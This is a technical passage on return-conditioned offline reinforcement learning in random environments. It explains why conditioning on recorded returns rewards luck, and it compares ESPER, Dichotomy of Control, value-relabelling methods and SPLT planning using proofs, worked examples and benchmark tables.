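| 2 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| 3 | 0.34 | 0.90 |
| 4 | 0.23 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 0.17 | 0.90 |
| Limit | 0.10 | 0.90 |

In the middle column, the agent eventually takes the high action whatever the command. As it pursues 100 more often, a growing share of the episodes that return 50 are failed attempts at 100, so relabelling trains the policy to take the high action when asked for 50. This happens even though the user's target never changed and the data still contain episodes that achieved it.

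With two outcomes, the policy stops changing when each outcome occurs as often as the agent is asked for it, or when the agent no longer takes one of the actions. In this example, even the high action returns 50 in 10% of episodes, which is more often than the agent is asked for 50, so the agent eventually stops taking the low action. More reliable actions reduce the problem but don't remove it. If both actions had their usual result 99% of the time, the success rate for requests of 50 would be 0.98 after one round but would eventually fall to 0.80. Mixing in 10% random actions, as in the simplified Online Decision Transformer, would hold the success rate in the original example at about 0.45.

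Training only on episodes that met their own command amounts to repeated success conditioning, which Štrupl and colleagues call by an older name, reward-weighted regression. It converges to the best policy even in random environments, but they note that it learns more slowly because it discards so many episodes. If the agent achieves its target in one episode in a hundred, 99% of the data is discarded. This training also reinforces any behavior that achieves the target, including behavior the user didn't intend.

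Giving the agent no other commands also avoids the averaging, as it does in a single round.

Keeping the episodes with the highest returns can help or hurt. If the only possible returns are 0 and 1, the buffer fills with episodes in which the policy was asked for 1 and achieved it, and the loop again becomes reward-weighted regression. If high returns are rare even under the best actions and attempts at them often end in low returns, the same rule can steer the agent away from aiming for moderate returns, even when that would give a higher average return. The rule also discards episodes with returns near 50 whenever higher-return episodes replace them, though a user who wants a return of 50 needs those examples.

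Srivastava and colleagues' agents forgot less than this might suggest. The agent whose returns closely followed its commands had spent most of its later training on episodes with near-maximum returns, so its network must have retained what it learned earlier about low returns. Other agents, however, didn't produce very low returns when commanded to.

### Commanding an expected return

Schmidhuber had reserved the loop for deterministic environments. For random ones, according to Štrupl and colleagues, he proposed working with expected returns. In the example above, each action would then be labeled with its average return, 55 for the low action and 95 for the high one. An agent commanded to earn 55 would take the low action every time. Retraining would do no damage, because a failed attempt at 100 would no longer count as a demonstration of how to get 50.

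The command would also specify an average return rather than the return of a single episode. No action here has an average return of 50, so no training examples would match a command of 50, and an agent that fulfilled a command of 55 perfectly would still get a return of 100 in one episode out of ten. In longer tasks, the average return after an action depends on the agent's later actions, which change with each round of training. Labels computed from old episodes therefore go out of date, and keeping them current requires the kind of value estimate that upside-down reinforcement learning was meant to avoid.

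## Conditioning on what the agent controls

A policy commanded with an expected return needs training episodes labelled with expected returns. The obvious way to compute these labels is with a value function, but *You Can't Count on Luck*, by Keiran Paster, Sheila McIlraith and Jimmy Ba, uses clusters of episodes instead. Its method, ESPER, sorts the recorded episodes into clusters that differ in how the agent acted but not in how lucky it was, then labels each episode with its cluster's average return. A theorem in the paper describes which ways of sorting are safe.

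### The theorem

Let $I(\tau)$ be any label computed from a whole trajectory $\tau$, such as its return, final state or cluster number. Training fits a policy to predict the recorded actions from the label and the history so far, $h_t=(s_0,a_0,\dots,s_t)$. At run time the user commands a label $z$. The label is "consistently achievable" if the expected distance between $z$ and the label the policy achieves is zero, so in effect every episode must have the label $z$.

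The theorem assumes a perfect fit and covers every $z$ that sometimes occurs in the data. It states that $z$ is consistently achievable exactly when

$$p_\beta(s_{t+1}\mid h_t,a_t,\,I(\tau)=z)=p_\beta(s_{t+1}\mid h_t,a_t)$$

at every step. The right-hand side is the ordinary forecast of the next state, and the left-hand side is the forecast of someone who already knows the episode's label. A label that never improves the forecast is an environment-independent statistic.

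Bayes' rule gives another way to read the condition. The left-hand side divided by the right-hand side is

$$\frac{P_\beta(z\mid h_t,a_t,s_{t+1})}{P_\beta(z\mid h_t,a_t)},$$

so the two sides agree when the next state doesn't change the chance that the episode will end up with label $z$. The agent's own actions may change that chance as much as they like.

In a deterministic environment, every label passes, including the return, because the current state and action already determine the next state. In a random environment, a label that names the player who produced the episode passes because the player's identity was fixed before any random event occurred. A label that lists the player's actions can fail because those actions may depend on earlier random events. For example, if a driver brakes only when another car pulls out, the label "braked at step 3" reveals what the other car did at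 step 2.

### Why the condition is sufficient

The conditioned policy produces a trajectory with probability

$$\prod_t \pi(a_t\mid h_t,z)\;P(s_{t+1}\mid h_t,a_t).$$

A perfectly trained policy takes each action with probability $p_\beta(a_t\mid h_t,I(\tau)=z)$. Under the condition, the label doesn't change the transition probabilities given the history and action, so we can write each one as $p_\beta(s_{t+1}\mid h_t,a_t,I(\tau)=z)$. Multiplying the action and transition probabilities gives $p_\beta(\tau\mid I(\tau)=z)$, the frequency of that trajectory among the recorded episodes with label $z$. The policy therefore produces only trajectories with label $z$, so it always achieves $z$.

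The argument still holds approximately if the label carries a little information about the transitions. Suppose that knowing the label shifts the transition probabilities by at most $\delta$ in total variation distance at each of $T$ steps. The trajectory distributions with and without this shift then differ by at most $T\delta$, so the chance of missing the label is also at most $T\delta$. If $\delta = 0.001$, this bound is 0.01 over ten steps, but it reaches 1 over a thousand steps and no longer guarantees anything.

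### Why it isn't always necessary

The converse is easy to prove for an episode with a single transition. If $z$ is consistently achievable, every next state that can follow the policy's action produces the label $z$. The chance of $z$ is then one before and after the transition, so the ratio above is one and the condition holds.

The converse is false in longer episodes. At this point, the published proof switches from the conditioned policy's episodes to the behaviour policy's, and the behaviour policy may fail where the conditioned policy would succeed.

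Suppose a coin toss gives the agent a first reward of 20 or 30, and the agent then chooses a second reward of 20 or 30. After a 20, the behaviour policy picks each amount half the time. After a 30, it always picks 20. Three quarters of its episodes return 50, and a third of those begin with a 20. Knowing that the return was 50 therefore lowers the probability of a first reward of 20 from 1/2 to 1/3, so the label fails the test. But a policy conditioned on a return of 50 still achieves it every time, because it picks 30 after a 20 and 20 after a 30.

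Hitting a label in every episode requires only the weaker condition that no possible transition leads to a point from which the behaviour policy never achieved the label. The stronger condition is necessary for the policy's episodes to have the same distribution as the recorded episodes with that label. ESPER relies on these distributions matching, so the gap in the theorem doesn't undermine the method.

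Returns usually fail even the weaker condition. In the gambling environment, the low-stakes gamble has a 50% chance of returning 1. That chance rises to 100% after a win and falls to 0% after a loss, which no later action can reverse. Final states fail in the same way. In the two-state example from the previous section, an action reaches the matching state with probability $p$, but someone who knows the final state can predict the transition with certainty.

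Luck on the last step always has this effect if it changes the label, because the agent can no longer respond. The agent may be able to compensate for early luck, particularly if the target is moderate and the agent can still earn more or less. Return conditioning can therefore be more reliable in some random environments than the theorem as stated implies.

### Average returns as commands

Users want to command returns and not cluster numbers. If a set of clusters passes the test, let $m(z)$ be the average return of the recorded episodes in cluster $z$. The conditioned policy's episodes have the same distribution as those episodes, so

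$$\mathbb{E}[G\mid \text{command } z]=m(z).$$

The trainer can therefore replace each cluster number with $m(z)$ and let the user command that value. This merges any clusters that have the same average. A merged cluster still passes the test, because knowing that an episode came from one of several uninformative clusters is no more informative than knowing which one.

For example, suppose a game pays 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and a single move decides each game. Three players contribute 100 games each, and their moves win 30%, 50% and 80% of the time. The data then contain 160 wins and 140 losses.

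| Command | What the policy imitates | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| Return of 0 | the 140 losing games | 0.44 |
| Return of 1 | the 160 winning games | 0.61 |
| Return of 0.5 | no game has this label | undefined |
| Average return of 0.3 | the weakest player | 0.3 |
| Average return of 0.5 | the middle player | 0.5 |
| Average return of 0.8 | the strongest player | 0.8 |

No game ends with a return of 0.5, so 0.5 is meaningless as an exact return, but as an average it describes how the middle player plays, which the policy can reproduce. Conditioning on the average also widens the range of average returns the user can select, from 0.44–0.61 to 0.3–0.8, because the policy no longer mixes the three players together as it does when conditioned on a win or a loss.

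The guarantee covers only the average return. Every game played with a command of 0.5 still returns 0 or 1, so it misses the command by 0.5. In a game like this, the mean absolute tracking error for a command $m$ is $2m(1-m)$, which is largest at 0.5 and zero only at 0 and 1.

### Policies without memory

The theorem requires a policy that sees its whole history. Its first published version also covered policies that see only the current state, but *Dichotomy of Control* (Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2022) disproved that version with a small deterministic example. Each episode consists of two choices between actions 0 and 1, and the first choice does not affect the second state. One cluster contains the episodes 00 and 11, the other contains 01 and 10, and all four episodes are equally common. The clusters pass the test because the environment is deterministic.

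A policy without memory can't carry out the command for the first cluster. In that cluster, each action occurs half the time at each step, so the policy chooses at random twice and produces 01 or 10 in half its episodes. The current version of the theorem avoids this problem by conditioning on the history.

Yang and colleagues also proved that removing a policy's memory does not change its average return, provided that rewards and transitions depend only on the current state and action and that the label carries no information about either. This holds because expected return depends only on how often a policy takes each action in each state, and a policy without memory can match those frequencies. Suppose action 1 in the example gives a reward of 1 and action 0 gives none. The recorded episodes in the first cluster return 0 or 2, which averages 1. The policy without memory returns 0, 1 or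 2 with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, which also averages 1.

The payoffs also illustrate one of their objections to ESPER. The second cluster always returns exactly 1, so both clusters average 1 and a command of 1 merges them. The user gets a return of 0 or 2 in half of all episodes, although the data contained a way to get exactly 1 every time.

### The three phases of ESPER

The name is short for environment-stochasticity-independent representations. The first phase learns the clusters, the second computes their average returns, and the third trains the policy.

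#### Adversarial clustering

The first phase uses three networks. The clustering network, with parameters $\theta$, assigns each whole trajectory to one of a fixed number of clusters. A second network, trained together with the first, predicts each action from the state and the cluster. A third network, with parameters $\phi$, predicts the next state from the history, the action and the cluster.

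The state predictor minimises its own prediction error:

$$L(\phi)=\mathbb{E}\big[-\log p_\phi(s_{t+1}\mid h_t,a_t,I(\tau))\big].$$

The clustering network and the action predictor minimise

$$L(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\big[-\beta_{\text{act}}\log p_\theta(a_t\mid s_t,I(\tau))+\beta_{\text{adv}}\log p_\phi(s_{t+1}\mid h_t,a_t,I(\tau))\big],$$

where $\beta_{\text{act}}$ and $\beta_{\text{adv}}$ are weights that the engineer sets. Training alternates between the two losses.

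The second term of $L(\theta)$ has the opposite sign to $L(\phi)$, so it rewards the clustering network for making the next state harder to predict. This stops the network from giving lucky episodes their own cluster, because that cluster would help the state predictor. With a perfect predictor, $L(\phi)$ equals the uncertainty about the next state given the cluster. That uncertainty is greatest when the cluster carries no information about the next state, which is the theorem's condition.

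Putting every episode in the same cluster would satisfy the second term, because a single cluster carries no information about luck, but it would give the user nothing to choose between. The first term prevents this by rewarding clusters that help predict the agent's actions. $L(\phi)$ keeps the state predictor accurate, because a weak predictor would fail to detect information about luck in the clusters.

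#### Averaging and policy training

In the second phase, a network $f_\psi$ predicts the return from the cluster by minimising the squared error

$$L(\psi)=\mathbb{E}\big[(R-f_\psi(I(\tau)))^2\big].$$

The mean minimises squared error, so $f_\psi$ learns the average return of each cluster. In practice, it also receives the first state and first action of the trajectory, which improved results. It can produce a label $\hat R_t$ for every time step if the first phase clusters the remainder of the trajectory at each step.

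The third phase is ordinary return conditioning with the new labels. The policy minimises

$$L(\xi)=\mathbb{E}\big[-\log\pi_\xi(a_t\mid s_t,\hat R_t)\big].$$

The main experiments used a Decision Transformer as the policy, with the same training code as the original, though a simple feed-forward network performed about as well.

### ESPER by hand

The gambling environment is small enough to check which clusters minimize the loss in the first phase. Suppose the state after a gamble shows its outcome, both weights are 1, and both predictors are perfect. The table gives the remaining uncertainty in natural-log units. The clustering loss is the uncertainty about the action minus the uncertainty about the outcome.

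| Clusters | Uncertainty about the action | Uncertainty about the outcome | Clustering loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| One cluster for everything | 1.10 | 0.46 | 0.64 |
| One per return | 0.32 | 0 | 0.32 |
| One per action and outcome | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One per action | 0 | 0.46 | −0.46 |

Sorting by action has the lowest possible loss because it leaves no uncertainty about the action and the maximum uncertainty about the outcome, 0.46. Sorting by return, as the Decision Transformer's labels effectively do, leaves the low-stakes wins mixed with the safe action and reveals the result of every gamble.

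The second phase averages the returns. All 200 high-stakes episodes get the label −5, whether they won or lost. All 200 low-stakes episodes get −2.5, and the safe episodes get 1. In the third phase, the policy learns one action per label. A command of 1 selects the safe action every time, and the policy earns exactly 1, compared with an average of −0.17 for the return-conditioned policy.

When commanded to return −5 or −2.5, the policy does so on average but misses in every episode, by 10 and 3.5 respectively. A command of 5 no longer appears in the data. Ordinary return conditioning would be better for someone who wanted exactly 5, because it achieves that return half of the time.

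This example doesn't need ESPER's clusters. Because $f_\psi$ also receives the first action, it would learn −5, −2.5 and 1 even if the first phase put every episode in one cluster. In a longer task, the first action wouldn't be enough, because the return also depends on later actions. If a novice and an expert make the same opening move, the average return for that move lies between their results. Clustering can separate their episodes so that $f_\psi$ learns a different average for each.

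### Three random tasks

*You Can't Count on Luck* tests ESPER on the gambling environment and two games. The Connect Four data are a million steps from two policies. One usually makes its best move and sometimes a random one, and the other always drops its piece in the rightmost column. In a fifth of games, the agent faces an opponent that never blocks that column, so the second policy wins by stacking four pieces there. If it lost all its other games, its average return would be −0.6.

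The other game is a simplified version of 2048, a puzzle in which the player slides numbered tiles and merges equal ones while new tiles appear at random. The agent receives a reward of 1 for making a 128 tile and 0 otherwise. The dataset contains five million steps from a mixture of a random player and a trained expert.

The scores below are averages at each method's best target, with standard deviations over three training runs. Conservative Q-learning has no target. The highest possible average on each task is 1.0.

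| Method | Gambling | Connect Four | 2048 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESPER | 1.0 (0.0) | 0.99 (0.03) | 0.81 (0.06) |
| Conservative Q-learning | 1.0 (0.0) | 0.61 (0.05) | 0.70 (0.09) |
| Decision Transformer | −0.02 (0.24) | 0.80 (0.07) | 0.57 (0.05) |

ESPER clearly beats the Decision Transformer on all three tasks. Its lead over conservative Q-learning is clear in Connect Four but less certain in 2048, where the gap is a little under two standard errors.

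*You Can't Count on Luck* gives conflicting scores for the Decision Transformer on Connect Four. Its table lists 0.80, but its text gives a best average of 0.2 and equates that with winning 60% of games. Without draws, a 60% win rate does correspond to an average of 0.2, and 0.80 would correspond to 90%, so the lower figure isn't a simple misprint. The Decision Transformer beats conservative Q-learning at this game if the score is 0.80 but loses by a wide margin if it is 0.2. ESPER comes first either way. Later work has used the higher figure.

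#### Return tracking

The curve of achieved against commanded average returns matters more than the best score for judging whether a policy achieves the return it is asked for. In the gambling environment, ESPER's average return ranged from −5 to 1 as the target changed, while the Decision Transformer's bore little relation to the target. In Connect Four, ESPER could win or lose almost on command. It had learned different kinds of clusters for winning and losing play.

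In 2048, ESPER's win rate could be set anywhere from about 30%, matching the random player, to about 80%, matching the expert. The Decision Transformer never got above about 60%. This resembles the three-player game above, where selecting the winning games mixed good players with lucky ones.

ESPER's achieved returns closely matched their targets only when the targets were labels in its training data. For a target between two labels, or above the highest, the result depends on how the network interpolates or extrapolates. But a user can check which labels are in the data before running the policy. When returns are used as labels, this check doesn't show which targets are achievable, because a return can be common in the recorded episodes even if no command produces it on average.

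With more data, ESPER's win rate in 2048 moved closer to its target, while the Decision Transformer's didn't improve. More episodes bring ESPER's estimated averages closer to the true averages, which are the right labels.

In another experiment, Paster and colleagues tested the theorem's condition directly by training several agents with different settings on the gambling environment and measuring the accuracy of each agent's state predictor. The agents with the most accurate predictors earned the least. A fair gamble can be predicted accurately only if the cluster contains information about the result, so luck had affected those agents' labels.

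All three tasks give their reward at a single moment, so they don't test how an average-return command should change when rewards arrive throughout an episode. If the program subtracts each reward from the command, as the Decision Transformer does, a lucky early reward lowers the remaining command and moves the policy to a weaker style of play.

### Where the labels can go wrong

The adversarial phase depends on the state predictor. If the predictor can't learn how the environment behaves, it can't detect that a cluster contains information about luck. Even with unlimited data, ESPER's predictor can miss such information, because it models the next state as a normal distribution with a fixed variance of one, which makes its loss a squared error. Suppose the next state is −1, 0 or 1, with −1 and 1 equally likely, and a cluster reveals only whether it will be 0. The best prediction is 0 with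 or without the cluster, so the cluster doesn't reduce the average error and the adversarial phase doesn't penalize the leak.

Yang and colleagues point out that ESPER also cannot detect luck in the reward unless it affects the next state. Suppose a slot machine looks the same after a win as after a loss. Clusters that separate its wins from its losses pass the test for transitions, but their average returns reflect only luck. ESPER's training losses neither encourage nor prevent such clusters.

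Adversarial training is sensitive to settings such as the learning rate, and different runs can produce different clusters from the same data. The losses often don't distinguish good clusters from bad ones. With only two clusters for the gambling data, the clustering network would have to group two of the three actions, and all three possible groupings have the same loss. Grouping the two gambles gives labels of −3.75 and 1, but grouping the low-stakes gamble with the safe action gives −5 and −0.75, and no command then selects the safe action reliably. The extra input to $f_\psi$ would fix this one-step case, but it wouldn't separate different styles of later play within the same cluster.

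The second phase also has no obvious counterpart for commands that specify what the agent should see, because averaging several camera images gives a blur, whereas averaging returns gives another return.

The average also describes only the environment that produced the data. If an opponent in the recorded games often left one column open, a style of play that exploits the gap gets a high label, which is accurate for those games but wrong against a stronger opponent. *Adversarially Robust Decision Transformer* (2024) replaces the average with the return that the agent could secure against an opponent trying to minimise it. This label is more cautious and may be far below what the policy achieves against a weak opponent.

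### Later tests

ESPER did badly in the CARLA driving simulator when Li, Nie and colleagues (2023) compared it with other methods in *Uncertainty-Aware Decision Transformer for Stochastic Driving Environments*. They attribute this to hard-to-predict traffic and long episodes. Both explanations fit the theory, because other drivers' partly hidden intentions weaken the state predictor, and small leaks of information about luck into the clusters add up over many steps. Li and colleagues also found that return forecasts were more uncertain over 1,000 future steps than over 100, so a longer episode contains more luck that the clusters must not reveal.

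ESPER's labels are averages over recorded styles of play, so its best command roughly reproduces the best recorded player. *ACT* instead conditions on the advantage of each action, which it estimates with a learned value function. A value function can combine good decisions from different episodes into play that no recorded player achieved. *ACT* did better than earlier sequence models on benchmarks that included random environments, but that gain doesn't help someone who wants to command a win rate of 50%.

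*Latent Plan Transformer for Trajectory Abstraction* (2024) reports a Connect Four score of 0.99 for both its own method and ESPER. The ESPER score comes from the original ESPER paper, so this is not a replication. Both methods condition on a learned summary of the trajectory, but only ESPER uses an adversarial loss to keep luck out of the summary. Because the new method matches ESPER's Connect Four score without that loss, it is hard to credit ESPER's score to the loss in particular.

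## Other ways to remove luck from the command

ESPER checks whether its clusters help predict the next state, then converts each cluster to a single number, which it gives the policy as a command. Dichotomy of Control (Yang et al.) also checks rewards, and it gives the policy the full summary of the episode. Other methods don't use such summaries and instead either command an estimated value or plan with a model of the world.

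### Dichotomy of Control

An encoder network $q(z\mid\tau)$ reads a recorded episode $\tau$ and summarises it in a latent variable $z$, a list of numbers with no fixed meaning. The policy learns to predict each action from $z$ and the history $h_t$, which here includes past rewards. Training looks for the policy and encoder that minimise

$$\mathbb E_{\tau,\;z\sim q(z\mid\tau)}\Big[-\sum_t\log\pi(a_t\mid h_t,z)\Big]$$

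subject to

$$\mathrm{MI}(r_t;z\mid h_t,a_t)=0,\qquad \mathrm{MI}(s_{t+1};z\mid h_t,a_t)=0$$

at every step. MI is mutual information, which measures how much $z$ improves a forecast of the reward or next state for someone who already has the history and the action. The latent may reveal what the agent will do but not how chance will treat it.

Yang and colleagues test this on a slot machine with two arms. One version is a milder form of the earlier example in which the behaviour policy rarely took the good action. The good arm pays 1 on 90% of pulls and the bad arm on 10%, but the behaviour policy pulls the good arm only 10% of the time, so a command of 1 again produces an even split between the arms. A latent that recorded the win would break the first constraint, but one that records the arm is allowed because it adds nothing to the forecast once the action is known. The latents for the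 two arms have average returns of 0.9 and 0.1, and the user can pick the one for the good arm.

(The two constraints should really be one, on the reward and next state together. If separate coin tosses decide them, a latent that records only whether the tosses matched reveals nothing about either alone, but it reveals one to anybody who sees the other. The loss used in practice does check them together.)

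#### Training and run time

No network can enforce a mutual information of exactly zero, so the practical method penalises leaks. A scoring network $f$ tries to tell the reward and next state that actually followed from pairs $(\tilde r,\tilde s')$ drawn at random from the data. It maximises

$$\mathbb E\Big[f(r_t,s_{t+1},z,h_t,a_t)-\log\mathbb E_{\tilde r,\tilde s'}\,e^{f(\tilde r,\tilde s',z,h_t,a_t)}\Big].$$

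If $z$ contains information about luck, $f$ can use it to score better. The encoder's loss includes that score with a positive weight, so the encoder learns to remove the information. As in ESPER, the two networks are trained against each other, and a weak $f$ will miss some of the information about luck left in $z$.

Two more networks help choose the command. One, $V(z)$, predicts the average return of episodes with latent $z$. The other learns a prior $p(z\mid s_0)$, the distribution of latents that occur from starting state $s_0$. At run time, the program draws many latents from the prior and gives the policy the one with the highest $V(z)$.

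#### The guarantee

Yang and colleagues call a policy consistent if

$$\mathbb E[G\mid z]=V(z),$$

meaning that the predicted average return is the one the policy achieves. They prove this for every latent that occurs in the data, given the constraints and two assumptions. The first is that rewards and transitions in the data follow the environment's true probabilities. This excludes, for example, data from an expert who could see more than the policy can. The second is that the policy and $V$ fit the data perfectly. The proof follows the one for ESPER, with reward probabilities added to the product.

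The guarantee also covers latents other than the best one. A user who wants an average of 50 could pick a latent with $V(z)$ near 50, although the published procedure always takes the highest. Choosing the highest also tends to select an overestimate. Suppose 100 latents all have a true average of 50, and the estimates have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 5. The highest estimate will be about 62.5, but the policy will still average 50. A user who picks the estimate closest to 50 gets the average they asked for. As with ESPER, only the average is guaranteed, so the returns of single episodes may be far from it.

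#### The experiments

On the slot machine, with 1,000 training episodes, Dichotomy of Control almost always pulled the better arm at every setting tested, from 10% to 50% of training pulls on that arm. Return conditioning and imitating only the winning episodes both split their pulls evenly between the arms.

The second test was FrozenLake, a 4×4 grid in which the agent may slip sideways when it tries to move. The data were 100 episodes of up to 100 steps from a trained agent, with some of its actions replaced by random ones. With 30% random actions, the Decision Transformer and Dichotomy of Control did about equally well. At 50%, Dichotomy of Control did better at every level of slipperiness. At 70%, the Decision Transformer did little better than plain imitation, while Dichotomy of Control still learned reasonable policies. This fits the theory, since luck should explain more of the successes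 when the agent that produced the data plays poorly.

Yang and colleagues also tested their method on simulated robot tasks with added noise. It generally beat the Decision Transformer, with larger gains on harder tasks such as controlling a humanoid. In these experiments the latent summarised only the next 20 steps (5 in one task), whereas the theorem assumes a single latent for the whole episode, so the theorem describes an idealised version of what they ran.

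They also compared their method with a variational autoencoder, which limits how much information $z$ contains, whatever its source. A tight limit leaves $z$ with too little information to distinguish styles of play, while a loose one allows it to include information about luck. They tried three limits for the autoencoder and only one penalty weight for their own method, so uneven tuning is unlikely to explain why their method did better.

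### Does its criticism of ESPER hold?

Yang and colleagues make three objections to ESPER, but their experiments don't include it, so the objections have to stand on argument.

The counterexample about policies without memory is correct, and *You Can't Count on Luck* now acknowledges it. It matters little in practice, because ESPER's policies did about as well without memory.

The objection about luck in rewards applies to the theorem, which constrains only transitions. But in the published pseudocode, ESPER's clustering network takes states and actions as input, not rewards. If a slot machine looks the same after a win as after a loss, the network can't separate wins from losses, so each arm gets its correct average. ESPER should therefore solve the slot-machine test too.

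Luck can still affect the clusters through the gambler's reactions. Suppose a gambler in the data stops after a win and plays on after a loss, and the state doesn't show which occurred. Clusters that help predict the gambler's actions will separate early winners from early losers. The cluster "one pull, then stop" gets the label 1, because every episode in it began with a win. A policy that copies this behavior wins no more often than the machine pays out. Dichotomy of Control rules out this cluster because the first reward can be predicted from it.

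The last objection is that ESPER merges different behaviours that have the same average return. The average stays correct, but merging can cause serious problems when actions are continuous. If some drivers pass an obstacle on the left and others on the right, with equal returns, a network trained on squared error will steer between the two and hit the obstacle. Conditioning the network on a latent variable that encodes which side to take can prevent this.

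### Commanding an estimated value

A simpler remedy is to train a value function and use its estimates as labels. An action that once earned a high return by luck is then labeled with its average return, provided the estimate averages over chance outcomes. Some popular methods of this kind use estimates that don't.

#### The larger of two numbers

Yamagata, Khalil and Santos-Rodríguez (2022), in *Q-learning Decision Transformer*, first run conservative Q-learning and then relabel each episode from its end to its start:

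$$\hat R_{t-1}=r_{t-1}+\max\big(\hat R_t,\ \hat V(s_t)\big).$$

A method that combines the Decision Transformer with conservative Q-learning replaces the recorded return from $s_t$ onward with the estimated value $\hat V(s_t)$ whenever the estimate is higher. The aim is to help the policy stitch together good parts of different episodes. After training on 100 episodes of random movement on a small grid, the Decision Transformer averaged 15.9, conservative Q-learning 40.0 and the combined method 42.2.

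The rule doesn't remove good luck, because the maximum keeps any recorded return above the estimate. In the one-step gambling example, it changes nothing, so a command of 5 still selects the high-stakes gamble. If that choice came second in a longer episode, the rule would make the first step's labels worse. The best policy averages 1 from the gambling state, but the labels would average 1.67, because the returns of −15 and −6 would all rise to 1 while the lucky 5s stayed. The rule also erases labels for low returns, and a user who wants a modest result may need them.

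#### Advantages

*ACT* labels each action with its advantage, so the command means "act this much better than the reference policy would from here". In an episode without discounting, these commands add up to a total:

$$\mathbb E_\pi[G]-\mathbb E_{\text{ref}}[G]=\mathbb E_\pi\Big[\sum_t A(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

If the reference policy has an average return of 40 over ten steps, commanding an advantage of 1 at every step should give an average return of 50. This works only if every state has an action with that advantage. The published method instead trains a network to predict the largest advantage recorded in each state and always commands the predicted value.

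The command restarts from the current state's value at each step, which helps in a random environment. Suppose a policy is commanded to get an expected return of 50, and its action is equally likely to lead to a state worth 60 or one worth 40. If the command stayed at 50, the policy would aim for 50 in the better state and get at most 40 in the worse one, so it would average at most 45.

Whether the label includes luck depends on how the trainer estimates the advantage. Subtracting $V(s)$ from $Q(s,a)$ excludes luck, because both are averages over everything that might follow. For tasks with rare rewards, where $Q$ is hard to learn, *ACT* uses generalised advantage estimation, which mixes in recorded rewards. A parameter $\lambda$ sets how many recorded rewards it uses. At $\lambda=1$ the label is the recorded return minus $V(s)$, which is fixed for each state, so the label includes all the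 luck. Even at $\lambda=0$ it includes the luck of one transition, which is all the luck in the gambling example.

#### Averaging before choosing

Luck can also inflate the value function. *ACT* trains $V$ by expectile regression, a squared-error regression that penalises underestimates more than overestimates. This is a common way to estimate the value of the best recorded action without searching over actions. However, the printed formula applies it to single samples of $r+V(s')$, which can be high because of a good action or a lucky outcome.

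In the gambling example, an expectile setting of 0.5 gives the ordinary average, −2.17. A setting of 0.9 gives 1.93, and the estimate approaches 5 as the setting approaches 1, although the best achievable average is 1. A policy trained on such values could reject a guaranteed 1.5 to reach the gambling state. The remedy is to average over chance first, which gives $Q(s,a)$, and then favour the better actions.

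Conservative Q-learning, by contrast, tends to underestimate returns. If an action labelled 50 has an average return of 60, a user who commands 50 will overshoot. Overshooting is welcome in a benchmark, but not when a return above 50 does harm.

#### A critic beside the command

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Critic-Guided Decision Transformer for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, keep recorded returns as commands and correct the policy during training. A critic network predicts the mean $\mu$ and spread $\sigma$ of the return that follows an action. The policy imitates the recorded action, but it also pays a penalty based on

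$$u=\frac{R_t-\mu_t}{\sigma_t},$$

where $R_t$ is the commanded return and $\mu_t$ and $\sigma_t$ describe the policy's own action. The command then roughly means "take an action whose average return is this". The method weights shortfalls and overshoots separately. Equal weights suit a user who wants the target itself, while a heavier weight on shortfalls pushes the average above it.

The paper's motivating example has a gamble that pays 100 once in a hundred tries and a safe action that always pays 10. With a command of 10, the critic favours the safe action. With a command of 100, the formula oddly makes the gamble look closer to the target, unless the critic overestimates the safe action's spread. The gamble averages 1 with a standard deviation of about 10, so its $u$ is about 10. The safe action misses by 90, and dividing by its almost zero spread makes its $u$ enormous. The correction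 seems more trustworthy for commands that some action achieves on average.

A critic can also raise scores where luck is a minor problem. *Trust Guided Decision Transformer* (2026) reports that a critic raised a Decision Transformer's score from 67.6 to 96.8 on data from a half-trained hopping robot. That benchmark is nearly deterministic, so the gain is only weak evidence that a critic removes luck from the command.

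### Planning over possible futures

Villaflor, Huang and colleagues (2022) do not use a command in *Addressing Optimism Bias in Sequence Modeling for Reinforcement Learning*. Their SPLT Transformer trains one model of how the agent behaves and another of how the world responds, each with its own latent variable of at most four yes-or-no values. In driving, one setting of the policy latent might mean "follow closely", and one setting of the world latent might mean "the car ahead brakes".

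With 16 settings of each latent, there are at most 256 combinations. At every step the program simulates all of them, predicts a return $\hat R_{ij}$ for policy setting $i$ and world setting $j$, and selects the policy setting that solves

$$\max_i\ \min_j\ \hat R_{ij}.$$

It carries out the first action of that plan and then plans again. Each setting stays fixed throughout a simulated future, so the number of futures doesn't grow with the length of the plan.

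One of their tests places the agent behind another car, which brakes hard in half of the episodes and speeds away in the rest. The agent earns reward for distance and loses 100 if it crashes.

| Method | Average return | Episodes without a crash |
|---|---|---|
| Decision Transformer, target at the highest recorded return | 28.5 | 50% |
| Decision Transformer, target at the best controller's average | 68.9 | 100% |
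| Decision Transformer, target tuned by hand | 73.4 | 100% |
| Imitation without a target | 58.0 | 100% |
| SPLT Transformer | 78.5 | 100% |
| Best recorded controller | 78.6 | 100% |

With the highest target, the Decision Transformer crashed whenever the car ahead braked. With the more moderate target, it never crashed, but its return was about 10 below the target because it didn't take full advantage of the episodes with a clear road. A fixed target can't suit both kinds of episode, but the planner can respond to what the other car does.

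SPLT's advantage was smaller in the CARLA driving simulator. In an unfamiliar town, SPLT completed 96.3% of routes, a Decision Transformer with a tuned target completed 96.0%, and implicit Q-learning, a value-based method, completed 99.0%. On a harder set of routes, the tuned Decision Transformer scored 70.4 and SPLT 68.5, a difference within the variation between runs. Villaflor and colleagues point out that the tuned targets were arbitrary and would be hard to guess without trying them in the environment.

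#### Luck in the latents

Yang and colleagues object that SPLT only moves luck from the command into its latents. The policy encoder's input includes the environment's behavior as well as the agent's actions, and the training penalty on the information it stores is very weak. A value of the policy latent could therefore come to mean "keep going, and the car ahead keeps going too", even though the agent controls only its own car.

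The objection is right about SPLT's training but leaves out part of its planning. SPLT pairs each setting of the policy latent with every setting of the world latent, including one in which the car ahead brakes, and scores the policy setting by the worst result. A policy setting therefore isn't chosen just because it once went well. Luck in the policy latent still does harm if the world model predicts badly for pairs that rarely occurred together, or if no world setting represents the danger. The recorded driving included some collisions, which probably helped. The poor FrozenLake result doesn't show whether SPLT has this problem, because the variational autoencoder tested there wasn't SPLT and didn't plan against the worst case.

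A drawback of planning for the worst is that it ignores probabilities. Given a choice between a certain return of 1 and a 99% chance of 100, the rule selects the certain 1 if any world setting represents the gamble failing.

### Opponents

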